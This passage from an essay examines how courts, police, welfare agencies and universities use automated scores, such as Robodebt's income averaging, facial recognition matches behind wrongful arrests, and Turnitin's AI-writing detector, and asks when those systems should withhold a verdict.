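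They think the problem of bare statistics is overstated, and their own example largely avoids it. The car caused the image, so the software uses individualised evidence in Thomson's sense. A program that also considered how many delivery drivers use that road would add something closer to Blue's market share. Both programs could print "80%", and a judge would have to know what went into the figure to tell them apart.

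The employment question has no hidden fact behind it, so an 80% prediction means that courts would rule for the cyclist in 80 of 100 such cases, perhaps because judges differ. If courts applied the 50% rule to such predictions, they would rule for her in all 100. With $1 million at stake, the parties might now settle for about $800,000, but under the new rule they would settle for close to the full million. A plaintiff with a 20% chance would have nothing to bargain with. Cases at 49% and 51%, which now settle for similar sums, would have opposite outcomes, and the parties would fight over which software to use.

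Casey and Niblett consider three alternatives:

- The court could award damages in proportion to the probability, here $800,000. But then a company with a 2% chance of losing would always have to pay something.
- It could pick 80 of every 100 such defendants at random and hold them fully liable. This keeps the overall rate the same but treats identical people differently by lot.
- It could let the software decide only when the probability is below 5% or above 95%, and send everything else to a judge.

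The last of these is an abstention rule with two limits. Casey and Niblett admit that it may seem a sensible compromise, but point out that somebody still has to choose the limits. A court that wants to clear its backlog will be tempted to move them towards 50%, which brings back the problems of the simple rule. Even above 95%, a human judge would have decided some cases differently. Niblett co-founded Blue J, a company that applies machine learning to tax and employment law, so he has a commercial interest in the subject, but the article does not promote automated rulings.

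A judge could also treat the prediction as advice. This saves less time, and Casey and Niblett cite research in which judges who could choose whether to follow a risk score became more biased in the ways they already were. European law on automated decisions also raises the question of when a score that people rely on counts as the decision itself.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used a much simpler calculation that didn't require machine learning. From 2015, the government compared the income that welfare recipients reported with their annual income in tax records. If the figures differed, it asked the recipient to explain. When people did not reply or could not supply old payslips, the system often spread their annual income evenly over 26 fortnights and calculated a debt from the result. But the law based most of these payments on what a person earned in each fortnight.

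A simplified example shows how this creates a debt. Suppose the benefit is $500 a fortnight, and a recipient loses 50 cents of it for every dollar earned above $400. Maria is out of work for the first 13 fortnights of the year, correctly reports no income, and receives $6,500. She then finds a job that pays $2,000 a fortnight and stops claiming.

| | Income per fortnight while claiming | Correct benefit per fortnight | Correct total | Apparent debt |
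|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | $0 | $500 | $6,500 | $0 |
| After averaging | $1,000 | $200 | $2,600 | $3,900 |

Maria earned $26,000 that year, an average of $1,000 a fortnight, although she did not earn that amount in any fortnight. The calculation reduces each of her 13 payments by $300 and produces a debt of $3,900, although she owes nothing.

An annual average is weaker evidence than Blue's market share. The market share makes it 80% likely that the bus was blue, but for someone with irregular work, an annual average may not even be a probable estimate of their income in a particular fortnight. A mismatch between the two records could justify asking for payslips or bank statements, but if nobody could get them, the government had not shown that there was a debt. In practice, the scheme moved the burden of proof, because it billed people who could not document their earnings from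 years earlier.

Deanna Amato challenged one of these debts in the Federal Court of Australia. In November 2019, the government agreed to orders in her favour before a contested hearing. The court declared that the demand for payment was not valid because the decision-maker could not have been satisfied, on the information available, that she owed the debt. The 10% penalty added to the debt also had no proper basis. In a later class action, a Federal Court judge put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from some 433,000 people.

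In July 2023, a Royal Commission, a public inquiry with strong legal powers, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that government lawyers had advised before the scheme began that averaging income in this way would not comply with social security law, and that officials had gone ahead without changing the legislation. Its 57 recommendations included a consistent legal framework for automated decisions in government services, with a clear way for affected people to have a decision reviewed.

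## Arrests based on a facial recognition match

A wrong facial recognition match can lead police to arrest an innocent person, and some of those arrested have cleared their names only by showing that they were somewhere else at the time. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* counts over a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years. That figure leaves out any mistakes that never came to light, and calculating an error rate would also require the number of searches that police ran.

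### How a face search works

An officer starts with a probe image, which is a picture of the unknown person, often a still from a security camera. The software finds the face, and a neural network converts it into a list of numbers called a template. Developers train the network to produce similar templates for photos of the same person and different templates for photos of different people. The police database holds a template for every stored photo, such as a mug shot or a driving licence picture.

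The software compares the probe with every template in the database and calculates a similarity score for each. A common measure treats the two lists, a and b, as directions in space and takes the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|).

The score is 1 when the lists point in exactly the same direction. Some vendors convert the score to their own scale. The software ranks the photos by score and returns either a fixed number of candidates or everyone above a threshold. An analyst usually looks through the candidates and may pick one as a lead.

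A similarity score measures only how alike two photos are, but it is easily mistaken for a probability. When police in Florida arrested Robert Dillon in 2024, local news coverage described the result as a 93% match, which sounds like a 93% chance that Dillon was the man in the picture. The score doesn't reflect how many strangers in the database look just as similar, or whether the culprit is in the database at all.

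If the culprit has never had a mug shot, software that returns a fixed number of candidates will still return that many, starting with whoever in the database looks most like the culprit. A larger database makes this worse because it is more likely to contain a very close lookalike.

A threshold helps because it lets the software return no match. How much it helps depends on the false match rate, the share of comparisons between two different people that score above the threshold. Even at a rate of one in a million, an average of ten strangers will pass in a search of ten million images. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that no stranger passes is about one in 22,000.

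| False match rate | Strangers returned from 10,000 images | From 10 million | From 200 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 0.01 | 10 | 200 |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 2 |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.000001 | 0.001 | 0.02 |

Police can lower the false match rate by raising the match threshold, but they will then miss more of the people they are looking for, because poor light or an old photo lowers the right person's score.

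If the police ran 100 searches of the ten million images at a false match rate of one in a million, they would get about 1,000 wrong names. If the culprit were in the database for 50 of those searches and the software returned him in 45, they would also get 45 right names, so a name on the list would be right about 4% of the time. An analyst who picks the candidate who looks most like the culprit should do better than that, but how much better depends on the photos and the analyst.

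James Craig, a former Detroit police chief, once guessed at a similar figure, saying that facial recognition used by itself would misidentify people 96% of the time. The American Civil Liberties Union quoted him in its *First Amended Complaint* (2023), filed on behalf of Robert Williams, whom Detroit police had wrongly arrested in 2020.

A face match, like the blurry number plate in Casey and Niblett's example, is individualised evidence in Thomson's sense, so a court that distrusts bare statistics could accept it in principle. But the probability that the match is correct may be low, and the officer usually doesn't know what it is.

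### Osorio's suit in Kentucky

Alain Vizcay Osorio went to jail on suspicion of cheque fraud after a facial recognition search returned him as a match. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025, after he showed that he had not been at the bank when someone presented the cheque. He sued Ryan Kilmer, a detective in Florence, Kentucky, for false arrest and malicious prosecution. He alleges that Kilmer relied solely on the match and failed to verify who the man in the picture was.

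On 6 November 2026, Judge S. Chad Meredith of the federal district court refused to dismiss the suit. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), which draws on a Reuters report, Meredith ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" that someone has committed a crime. He also declined, for now, to give Kilmer qualified immunity, which protects US officials from paying damages unless they broke clearly established law.

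The case has not yet gone to trial, and Kilmer denies wrongdoing. A judge who rules on a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation of the law. Other federal courts don't have to follow a district judge's ruling, although they may find it persuasive.

Police need only probable cause for an arrest, meaning a fair probability of crime, and a face match that was right one time in three might meet that standard. In *Maryland v. Pringle*, the Supreme Court upheld the arrest of one of three men in a car where police had found cocaine, after none of them would say whose it was. The Court thought the men might have been acting together, so the chance that each was guilty may have been higher than a third. With a face match, a detective who has only a name from a list can't tell whether the chance that it is right is one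 in three or one in thirty, and neither can the judge who signs the warrant.

Meredith also saw "good reason" to think that the judge would not have given Kilmer a warrant if Kilmer had fully explained how he settled on Osorio. US courts handle such disputes under the Supreme Court's decision in *Franks v. Delaware* (1978). If an officer misled the judge deliberately or recklessly, a court corrects the application and asks whether it would still show probable cause. For a face search, the court might have to add that the probe image was blurred or that there were other candidates on the list.

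### Woodruff and the witness who agreed with the software

Porcha Woodruff lost a similar suit in Detroit in August 2025. According to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), Laurence Walker reported in January 2023 that someone had stolen his car at gunpoint after he had spent several hours with a woman he did not know. The next day, a woman returned his stolen phone to a petrol station. Detective LaShauntia Oliver thought that the woman on the station's video matched the description Walker had given, and asked for a face search.

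The search produced 73 candidates. An investigator narrowed them to one, Woodruff, and two colleagues reviewed the choice. Another detective then put an eight-year-old mug shot of Woodruff into a photo line-up. Walker picked Woodruff's photo and, when Oliver asked, said he was sure. A police captain, a prosecutor and a magistrate each approved the warrant.

When Oliver saw Woodruff in custody, she realised at once they had the wrong person. Woodruff was eight months pregnant, and the woman in the video was not. But Oliver felt she could not "just disregard the warrant". She tried and failed to reach the prosecutor, then told the magistrate, who answered that only a prosecutor or a judge could dismiss it. Woodruff left the detention centre that evening and went to hospital with contractions. The charges stood for almost three more weeks.

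The court ruled for Oliver on every count without a trial. The ruling doesn't directly contradict *Osorio*, because the facts differ on the point that mattered to Meredith. Oliver had an eyewitness who had spent hours with the suspect, while Osorio alleges that Kilmer had only the match. Woodruff's case had also reached a later stage, when the court could consider sworn testimony and documents.

Walker's choice may not have been real corroboration. In a brief supporting Woodruff, the ACLU (2024) argued that a witness identification based solely on a face search is inherently suggestive. The software searches a huge number of faces for those most like the culprit's. If it finds an innocent lookalike, the same resemblance is likely to mislead the witness.

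A witness picking a suspect from a line-up is weaker evidence of guilt when an innocent suspect is likely to look like the culprit. Suppose a witness would pick the real culprit 60% of the time and an ordinary innocent suspect 10% of the time. A pick is then six times as likely if the suspect is guilty, so it raises a 50% probability of guilt to 86%. Now suppose the innocent suspect is a close lookalike, whom the witness would pick 40% of the time. The pick is then only 1.5 times as likely if the suspect is guilty, and the probability rises from 50% to 60%. A captain or prosecutor who reads that a confident witness picked the suspect can't tell which case applies.

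Evidence unrelated to the suspect's face would be more useful, and Detroit's police had some. Two days before Oliver requested the warrant, they had arrested a man driving Walker's car. When shown a picture of the woman, he called her Trinidad, the same name Walker had given, and said they were Facebook friends.

Under the June 2024 settlement of Williams's suit, Detroit police may not arrest someone solely because of a face search or a line-up that directly follows one. If this rule had been in force when Woodruff was arrested, Oliver would have had to look for other evidence first.

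### What police left out of the warrant

In Cleveland, officers investigating a killing ran a face search through Clearview AI, a company with a database of photos collected from the internet, and came to suspect Qeyeon Tolbert. They obtained a warrant to search his home without telling the judge about the face search. After they found evidence there, prosecutors charged Tolbert with murder. In January 2025 the trial judge barred prosecutors from using that evidence.

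Prosecutors appealed to Ohio's 8th District Court of Appeals. The ACLU of Ohio explains in *ACLU Ohio files amicus brief raising concerns about use facial recognition technology* that Clearview includes a disclaimer with its results that they are not a reliable identification. In a brief supporting Tolbert, NACDL, the US association of criminal defence lawyers, argues that the warrant was defective because the detective intentionally or recklessly made false statements.

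*Tolbert* is a harder case than the suits for damages because the match might have been right. US courts accept that suppressing evidence can let a guilty person go free, because it discourages illegal searches. The trial judge's ruling depended on what the police knew and disclosed when they applied for the warrant, and finding evidence later doesn't change whether that application was honest.

Police accused Robert Dillon, who lives in Fort Myers, Florida, of trying to lure a child at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles away. According to the ACLU of Florida's *Florida man sues police over wrongful arrest due to false facial recognition*, they relied on a facial recognition search using grainy surveillance photos and on a restaurant employee who picked Dillon from a line-up. The suspect was supposedly a regular at the restaurant, which is unlikely for someone living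 on the other side of the state. According to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), the warrant application did not mention that the probe image was of poor quality, or that a search of number plate records had indicated that Dillon's cars were not in the county around that day. These are the plaintiff's allegations, but the number plate search shows that a useful check can take little effort.

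Angela Lipps, who lives in Tennessee, is suing over her arrest for bank fraud in North Dakota. According to *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman who spent six months* (McConvey, 2026), her complaint alleges that police treated a facial recognition result as probable cause without corroborating evidence. Accounts of her time in jail range from 108 days to six months, and dates given by the Fargo news site InForum explain most of the difference. Officers arrested Lipps on 14 July 2025, and she spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail before North Dakota police collected her. She was released on 24 December, a little over five months after her arrest, once her bank records showed she was in Tennessee at the time of the fraud. Police could have asked for those records before arresting her.

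### Does "investigative lead only" withhold a verdict?

Many police forces already have a rule against what Osorio, Dillon and Lipps describe. Osorio's complaint cites a Florence police policy that treats face searches only as a source of leads. Under a model policy from the Kentucky League of Cities (2025), a face search does not by itself establish probable cause to arrest someone or search a home. Under such policies, detectives are supposed to decide identity themselves, without a verdict from the system.

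Officers can know that a facial recognition match needs corroboration and still make an arrest without it. In Reno, Nevada, a casino's facial recognition system matched a customer, Jason Killinger, to a man the casino had banned. Killinger showed identity documents in his own name, but the officer, Richard Jager, arrested him anyway. According to the amended complaint, quoted in Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*, Jager accepted full responsibility under oath in January 2026 and agreed that such an arrest required corroboration, which he did not have.

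The "lead only" label fails partly because it is attached to a single name and doesn't show the other candidates, so a lead looks the same as an answer. By the time Oliver saw the result in Woodruff's case, colleagues had cut 73 candidates to one name and checked each other's work. A judge who reads a warrant application sees even less of the uncertainty, and none if the detective leaves out the search.

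The warning label amounts to deferral only if the person who receives the case has another way to decide it, such as checking phone records or an alibi. A detective who just compares the two photos is mostly repeating the software's comparison and will tend to be fooled by the same faces. The Detroit settlement comes closer to deferral because its rule applies to the arrest and specifies what can't count as corroboration. Legislators can also act at the warrant stage. ID Tech reports that a New Jersey committee has advanced a bill to limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants.

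Under such rules, police may be unable to make an arrest when a blurred video is the only evidence, and some of the people they leave alone will be guilty. This is a reason to investigate a lead further, not to make an arrest, since police don't have to decide on the day the search comes back whether to arrest someone or leave them alone.

### Mobile Fortify and the "definitive" match

US immigration officers have worked under nearly the opposite policy. Officers of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) use a phone app called Mobile Fortify to photograph a person's face in the street and search government records for a match. The news site 404 Media, which revealed the app in June 2025, reported that it could search about 200 million images.

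In October 2025 Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, told 404 Media about a briefing the committee had received from ICE officials. According to Thompson, the officials said that they regarded an apparent match as a "definitive" determination of a person's status, and that an officer could ignore evidence of US citizenship, including a birth certificate, if the app indicated that the person was a foreigner. This is a political opponent's account, and ICE has not published a rule in those words.

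The Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, told reporters that the app is lawful, has a deliberately high matching threshold and searches only limited immigration datasets. The high threshold and limited datasets would both reduce false matches. For searches of 200 million images to produce an average of only one false match per hundred searches, the false match rate would have to be about one in 20 billion comparisons. A smaller dataset would allow a higher rate, but the department's reply did not include an error rate for photos that officers take outdoors on a phone.

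At least one case counts against calling the results definitive. According to a January 2026 report by 404 Media, an official testified in an Oregon lawsuit that officers had scanned the same detained woman twice and received two different names, at least one of which must have been wrong. Errors may be harder to notice in other searches. A citizen who has never had contact with the immigration system might not be in the relevant records, in which case any match the app returns is false.

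A birth certificate is also imperfect evidence, because it has no photograph and people sometimes carry forged or borrowed papers. An officer could reasonably check further when the app and a document conflict. A policy of ignoring the document is a mistake because the officer has most reason to doubt the match when the two disagree.

A September 2023 directive barred the department's agencies from using facial recognition as the sole basis for law enforcement or civil enforcement action. Wired reported in February 2026 that the department had since removed its department-wide limits on the technology. In January 2026, Illinois and Chicago sued the department in federal court over its use of the Mobile Fortify app and other immigration tactics. In their complaint, they said officers had used the app in the field more than 100,000 times.

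### Britain's dispute over the threshold

In Britain, the argument has been about how often the software itself should return nothing. Police can compare a probe image with millions of custody photos in the Police National Database. The Home Office asked the National Physical Laboratory, the country's measurement institute, to test the search software, and published the results in December 2025.

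The laboratory measured how often a search for somebody who was not in the database still returned a candidate. At a low threshold, this happened in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. A match at the same threshold was therefore much stronger evidence for some groups than for others.

The Guardian reported in December 2025 that police leaders had known about the bias since September 2024, when they received an earlier review by the laboratory. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias, according to the council's own documents. But the share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained of too few leads, and the council reversed the decision the following month.

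The higher threshold cut coverage, as the term is used in selective prediction, by three quarters. Before the change, 560 of every 1,000 searches returned a candidate, and afterwards 140 did. It is unclear from these figures how many of the 420 lost results included the right person. If most contained only lookalikes, the police lost little and had fewer false leads to check, but if most were correct, the change may have left many crimes unsolved. To find out, the forces would have had to follow up a sample of searches and record how many candidates turned out to be the person in the probe image.

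The council defended the return to the lower threshold as necessary to protect the public, and the Home Office pointed out that trained staff check every result by eye. That check should remove many false candidates, but it is weakest for close lookalikes. It also doesn't remove the bias, because staff would still have to rule out many more innocent Black women than innocent white men.

The Home Office also said it had bought a new algorithm in which independent testing had found no statistically significant bias. Software that distinguishes faces better can return more correct leads at the same false match rate, so the trade-off between fairness and leads should shrink. Someone will still have to choose the threshold. In 2024 the forces that wanted more leads got the decision reversed within a month, while the people wrongly returned in searches at the lower threshold did not know there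 was a decision to contest.

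## Turnitin's decision to withhold low AI-writing scores

Teachers, like Britain's police, have disputed whether software should hide its least reliable results. Turnitin, a company best known for its plagiarism checker, launched a detector for AI-written text in April 2023. Within weeks it found that low scores were less reliable and considered hiding them, but teachers wanted to see every score. Turnitin began hiding the low scores anyway in July 2024.

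### What the percentage means

A lecturer who opens a Turnitin report sees a percentage, such as 60%, which is the share of the essay that the software classifies as AI-written. It is easy to misread this as a 60% chance that the student cheated.

Turnitin's *AI writing FAQs UK* (2023) explains that the software splits an essay into overlapping segments of a few hundred words to assess each sentence in context. It scores each sentence from 0 (human) to 1 (AI). Guidance from the University of Liverpool reproduces an example from Turnitin in which the software highlights text that scores above 0.8. The AI-writing percentage is the highlighted share of the essay's prose, which excludes tables, bullet points, poems and code.

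Suppose two students each write an essay of 40 equally long sentences, and the cut-off is 0.8. In the first essay, 12 sentences score 0.99 and the rest score close to 0, so the report shows 30%. In the second, all 40 sentences score 0.82, so the report shows 100%. The second student looks far guiltier, but if every score in that essay were 0.04 lower, the report would show 0%.

Even an accurate AI-writing score doesn't show misconduct, because the lecturer may have allowed students to use AI. The University of Melbourne's *Turnitin* guide tells staff that the score does not indicate whether a student broke the rules.

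The percentage is also a rough measure of how much AI text an essay contains. Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* (2026) describes a test in which the researcher Lucky Atamhenwan gave Turnitin 81 sample essays. Turnitin flagged none of the fully human ones, but its score was often too high for essays that were 15% to 40% AI-written and consistently too low for those that were 70% or more.

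Annie Chechitelli, Turnitin's chief product officer, acknowledged in May 2023 that teachers had trouble interpreting the company's figures. Her own explanation may not have helped, because it confused two measures. She gave a "sentence-level false positive rate" of about 4% and said this meant that four of every 100 highlighted sentences might be human-written. A false positive rate is the share of human-written sentences that are highlighted, which can be very different from the share of highlighted sentences that are human-written.

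### How Turnitin came to hide scores below 20%

In the same post, Turnitin reported testing its software on 800,000 pieces of academic writing from before the release of ChatGPT. False positives were more common when the software detected less than 20% AI writing in a document. The company considered showing no percentage for these documents, but teachers objected that they would lose information and the chance to use their own judgement. Turnitin added an asterisk to mark the scores as less reliable.

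Turnitin also raised the minimum document length from 150 words to 300 because the detector was more accurate on longer texts. This is also abstention, but it depends on the document's length and not on its score.

In July 2024, Turnitin went further and stopped giving a number or highlighting any text when the result is between 1% and 19%, according to its *AI writing detection model*. The lecturer sees only "*%". Turnitin gives the risk of false positives as the reason.

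A simple model shows why false positives might mostly produce low scores. Suppose the software wrongly highlights 4% of human-written sentences, and each mistake is independent. In a human-written essay of 50 sentences, it would highlight two on average. Of such essays, 87% would score above zero, but only about one in 40,000 would reach 20%. If errors worked this way, hiding the low scores would protect almost every honest student.

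Under this rule, a student can paste 180 words from a chatbot into a 1,000-word essay and stay below the limit. Josh Johnston, Turnitin's vice-president of AI, told Times Higher Education that the company deliberately accepts missing some AI-written text to avoid unfounded accusations.

The abstention is also incomplete, because an essay in which the software finds nothing still gets 0%. A lecturer who sees "*%" therefore knows that the software found something, but not where. A suspicious lecturer may start looking for other faults, and the student has no particular passage to defend. Turnitin could avoid this by using one symbol for everything from 0% to 19%, but honest students would lose the reassurance of a 0% score.

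### Why a false score of 100% gets through

Turnitin's rule depends on how much text the software highlights, so it doesn't help an honest student whose whole essay looks like AI writing. These cases are much more common than the simple model predicts. Turnitin says it gives fewer than 1% of human-written documents a score above 20%. When it tested essays of at least 300 words by native and non-native English writers in 2023, the rate was slightly above 1% for both groups, which is hundreds of times higher than the model's one in 40,000.

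This is probably because the mistakes are correlated. If a student's style resembles AI writing in one sentence, it probably does in the next, and the software may highlight the whole essay. A high percentage then reflects one mistake repeated many times, although it looks like a lot of evidence.

Most submissions with high scores probably do involve AI use. Turnitin's *US Higher Education Students Outsourcing Writing to AI* (2026) reported that 19.4% of submissions in US higher education scored above 80%. At a false positive rate of 1%, no more than about one in 20 of those would be human-written. But students with an unusual writing style could face the same false accusation in every course they take.

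### The Adelphi University case

Orion Newby started at Adelphi University in New York in 2024. He is diagnosed with autism and was in a support programme called Bridges, where a tutor helped him with an essay for a world civilisation course. His professor, Micah Oelze, gave the essay a zero and reported him for using AI, citing a Turnitin score of 100%. According to Oelze's report, Newby denied that AI had written the essay but said he had used Grammarly, a writing assistant.

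Newby's parents ran the essay through two other detectors, and both gave it a 0% chance of being AI-written. Adelphi still recorded a violation and ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop. His parents hired a lawyer after learning that a second alleged offence could mean expulsion, according to CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins*.

Turnitin's *Using the AI Writing Report* says the score should not be the sole basis for action against a student and that people must judge whether misconduct occurred. It is unclear who at Adelphi made the original decision. The day after the finding, Oelze emailed Newby that he had expected the integrity office to make its own decision, but the office's notice said Oelze had found Newby responsible. When Newby appealed, Michael Lacombe, the integrity officer, replied that a group of faculty had reviewed the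 report and found the evidence sufficient.

Newby took Adelphi to the New York Supreme Court, which is a trial court despite its name. New York judges give private universities a lot of freedom over discipline, asking only whether the university had a rational basis for its decision and substantially followed its own rules. In January 2026, Judge Randy Sue Marber ruled against Adelphi on both points, annulled the finding and ordered the university to remove it from Newby's record (*Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, 2026).

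Marber rejected the evidence because of Oelze's email, not because AI detectors are unreliable. Oelze had suggested that Newby remind Lacombe "that your [E]ssay was not written with Al". Marber held that this at least undermined the accusation, which left the finding without a valid basis. However, Oelze may have been suggesting what Newby could say in an appeal without agreeing with it.

The other grounds were procedural. Adelphi's code of conduct promises students an adviser of their choice, and Newby did not get one. The code also requires a meaningful opportunity to be heard and a finding based on a preponderance of the relevant information, but Lacombe did not consider the results from the other two detectors. Finally, Lacombe both issued the original decision and ruled on the appeal, which Marber thought made the right to appeal meaningless.

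Newsday reported that Adelphi had argued that Turnitin was reliable and that Oelze had also relied on the essay's content and on ten years of grading. Marber did not rule on Turnitin's accuracy, or on whether a score of 100% could ever be enough evidence. The decision contains no finding that Newby had not used AI, although CBS News reported that the court had made one. A university that had the same score, held a fair hearing and had a professor who stood by the accusation might well have won.

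### Washington State University ends its contract

Two weeks after the Adelphi decision, Washington State University told its instructors that it had cancelled Turnitin's AI detector, though it kept the plagiarism checker. Vice Provost Bill Davis (2026) wrote in *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors* that the university had run 148,547 assessments through the detector in autumn 2024. He estimated that the detector would have wrongly flagged almost 1,485 of them at a false positive rate of 1%.

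This estimate is a little too high for a 1% false-positive rate, because only human-written work can produce a false positive. If AI had written a fifth of the assessments, the estimate would fall to about 1,190. But Davis notes that other studies have found higher rates than Turnitin's, especially for neurodivergent students and students who speak English as a second language.

The hearings provide more direct evidence of a problem. Between 2023 and 2025, a third of the university's hearing board cases about AI use ended in a finding of "not responsible" because the accuser had submitted only a detector result. That finding doesn't show that the students were innocent, but they went through a hearing over evidence that could not have justified a penalty.

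Washington State already refused to accept a detector result as the only evidence in a case, and it is keeping that policy. The policy has the same weakness as the "lead only" policies for face matches, because instructors could still make accusations without investigating further. Checking for other evidence before a hearing would have spared these students more than checking at the end.

Davis also objected that instructors could see the report but students could not, so students had no chance to raise a problem first. According to Turnitin's current guide, instructors can share the report with students. This helps if they do it before deciding whether to accuse someone.

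### The case for detectors

Early detectors were often poor. OpenAI released one in January 2023 and withdrew it that July because of its low accuracy. According to OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023), it labelled 26% of the AI-written texts in a difficult test set as "likely AI-written", along with 9% of the human-written ones. If half the texts checked were AI-written, that label would be right about 74% of the time.

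OpenAI's classifier could also avoid a verdict. *OpenAI pulls back AI-generated text detector, cites “low rate of accuracy”* says The Hindu newspaper had seen it give text from ChatGPT labels such as "unlikely AI-generated" and "unclear". An "unclear" label can catch doubtful cases, but OpenAI warned that the classifier was sometimes extremely confident in a wrong answer, especially on text unlike its training data.

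Some newer detectors make far fewer mistakes. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), University of Chicago economists Jabarian and Imas tested three commercial detectors (Pangram, OriginalityAI and GPTZero) and RoBERTa, an open-source detector trained on text from the much older model GPT-2. They collected 1,992 human-written passages from before 2020, including news articles, reviews, blogs, CVs and extracts from novels, and had four language models write passages of similar length on the same topics.

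The table gives the share of human-written passages that each detector wrongly flagged.

| Human-written text | Pangram | OriginalityAI | GPTZero | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novel extracts, about 970 words | 0% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 53% |
| News articles, about 460 words | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.0% | 78% |
| Amazon reviews, about 80 words | 0.5% | 1.7% | 2.4% | 31% |
| Amazon reviews under 50 words | 1.9% | Not tested | 3.0% | 29% |

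The commercial detectors did worse on short texts, which supports Turnitin's minimum length. OriginalityAI returned no score for some of the shortest passages, so Jabarian and Imas left it out of that comparison.

These results somewhat overstate the detectors' accuracy, because Jabarian and Imas chose the best threshold for each type of text using the same passages on which they measured the errors. They did not test Turnitin or any student essays. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, Pangram flagged none of the 1,992 human passages, but a detector that wrongly flags 0.15% of human passages would have about a 5% chance of flagging none in a sample that size. At that rate, Washington State's 148,547 assessments could still produce over 200 false flags.

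Jabarian and Imas suggest that an institution first decide the highest false positive rate it will accept, which they call a policy cap. It can then set each detector's threshold to meet the cap and compare how much AI text the detectors miss. This resembles Geifman and El-Yaniv's method of fixing a target error rate, except that the cap applies only to false accusations.

With false positives capped at 1% of human passages, GPTZero missed between 0.2% and 2.9% of the AI-written passages, depending on which model had written them. With a cap of 0.5%, it missed all of them, because it gave about 14 human passages such high scores that it could meet the cap only by flagging nothing. At the same 0.5% cap, Pangram missed less than 0.4% and OriginalityAI missed between 0.8% and 23%.

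A university can use a cap to check whether a detector's confident errors are rare enough before buying it. A display rule like Turnitin's can remove only errors with low scores.

Later tests also found few false positives but many more misses. The research group Epoch AI tested three detectors, in versions available in June 2026, on 495 human-written passages. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none, while OriginalityAI flagged 19, mostly fiction. When language models imitated a particular author's style, the detectors missed 10% to 18% of the texts. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) reports that Pangram wrongly flagged one of 5,000 human-written abstracts but missed 27% to 45% of AI-rewritten ones, depending on the field.

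A university that mainly wants to avoid false accusations might accept those misses. But it should not treat a clean result as proof of honesty, and this also applies to the two zero scores Newby's parents obtained.

### Non-native and autistic writers

In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 practice essays for TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the essays as AI-written (Do, 2026, *AI detectors and the fairness gap*). The same detectors were nearly perfect on essays by American 13- and 14-year-olds.

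Many early detectors looked for predictable wording, and people writing in a second language tend to use a smaller vocabulary. Liang's dissertation, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), reprints the study and describes an experiment that supports this explanation. The detectors flagged fewer of the TOEFL essays after ChatGPT edited their word choices to sound more like a native speaker's, and more of the American essays after it simplified their wording.

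Turnitin objected that the TOEFL essays were all under 150 words and that the study had not tested Turnitin's detector. In its own 2023 test, Turnitin found no significant difference between native and non-native writers for texts of at least 300 words, but a larger difference for shorter texts. Pangram reports that its detector flagged none of the 91 essays and 0.032% of 25,021 texts by English learners. Both companies were testing their own products, but independent researchers have since found similar results.

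Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran GPTZero on 7,462 applications to an American master's programme. They counted only essays that GPTZero labelled "AI written" with high confidence, and it flagged almost none from the three years before ChatGPT could have had much effect. They found no evidence that GPTZero wrongly flagged international applicants, or people who had taken an English test, more often than others.

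Other detectors are still unreliable on this kind of writing. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) tested 13 publicly available detectors on manuscripts by non-native academics, and measured false positives on the manuscripts written before ChatGPT. One detector flagged almost none of these earlier manuscripts, while another flagged all of them. Professional editing by humans lowered one detector's false positive rate from 17% to 8% but raised another's from 20% to 27%. A university therefore needs results for the detector it uses, on writing similar to its students' writing.

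There is less evidence about autistic writers. *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026) compared about 60,000 Reddit posts. OpenAI's old GPT-2 detector flagged 1.9% of posts from autism forums and 1.5% from general ones. The difference is statistically significant but small, and it is weak evidence of how Turnitin would treat an essay like Newby's.

### When a student uses AI to edit

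A detector that rarely flags untouched human writing may still flag an essay that a student wrote and then asked AI to polish. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of human-written abstracts after light AI editing, and GPTZero flagged 38% to 49%. Whether these flags are mistakes depends on what the university allows. If it permits AI help with grammar but not with content, the detector may have correctly found AI's influence even though the student broke no rule.

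Jabarian and Imas hoped that a strict cap would leave such help mostly unflagged. The results for edited abstracts make that doubtful, at least for Pangram, which had easily met their caps on unedited text. A lecturer who wants to know what the AI contributed would have to look at the student's drafts and version history, or ask the student to explain the argument, as Do recommends.

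## Meta's higher confidence threshold for removing posts

Social media companies also use detectors, in their case to find posts that break their rules, but they can't interview every author whose post looks doubtful. People publish hundreds of billions of posts and comments every quarter on Meta's Facebook and Instagram. In January 2025 Meta announced that its software would have to meet a much higher confidence threshold before removing a post or comment.

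### From a score to an action

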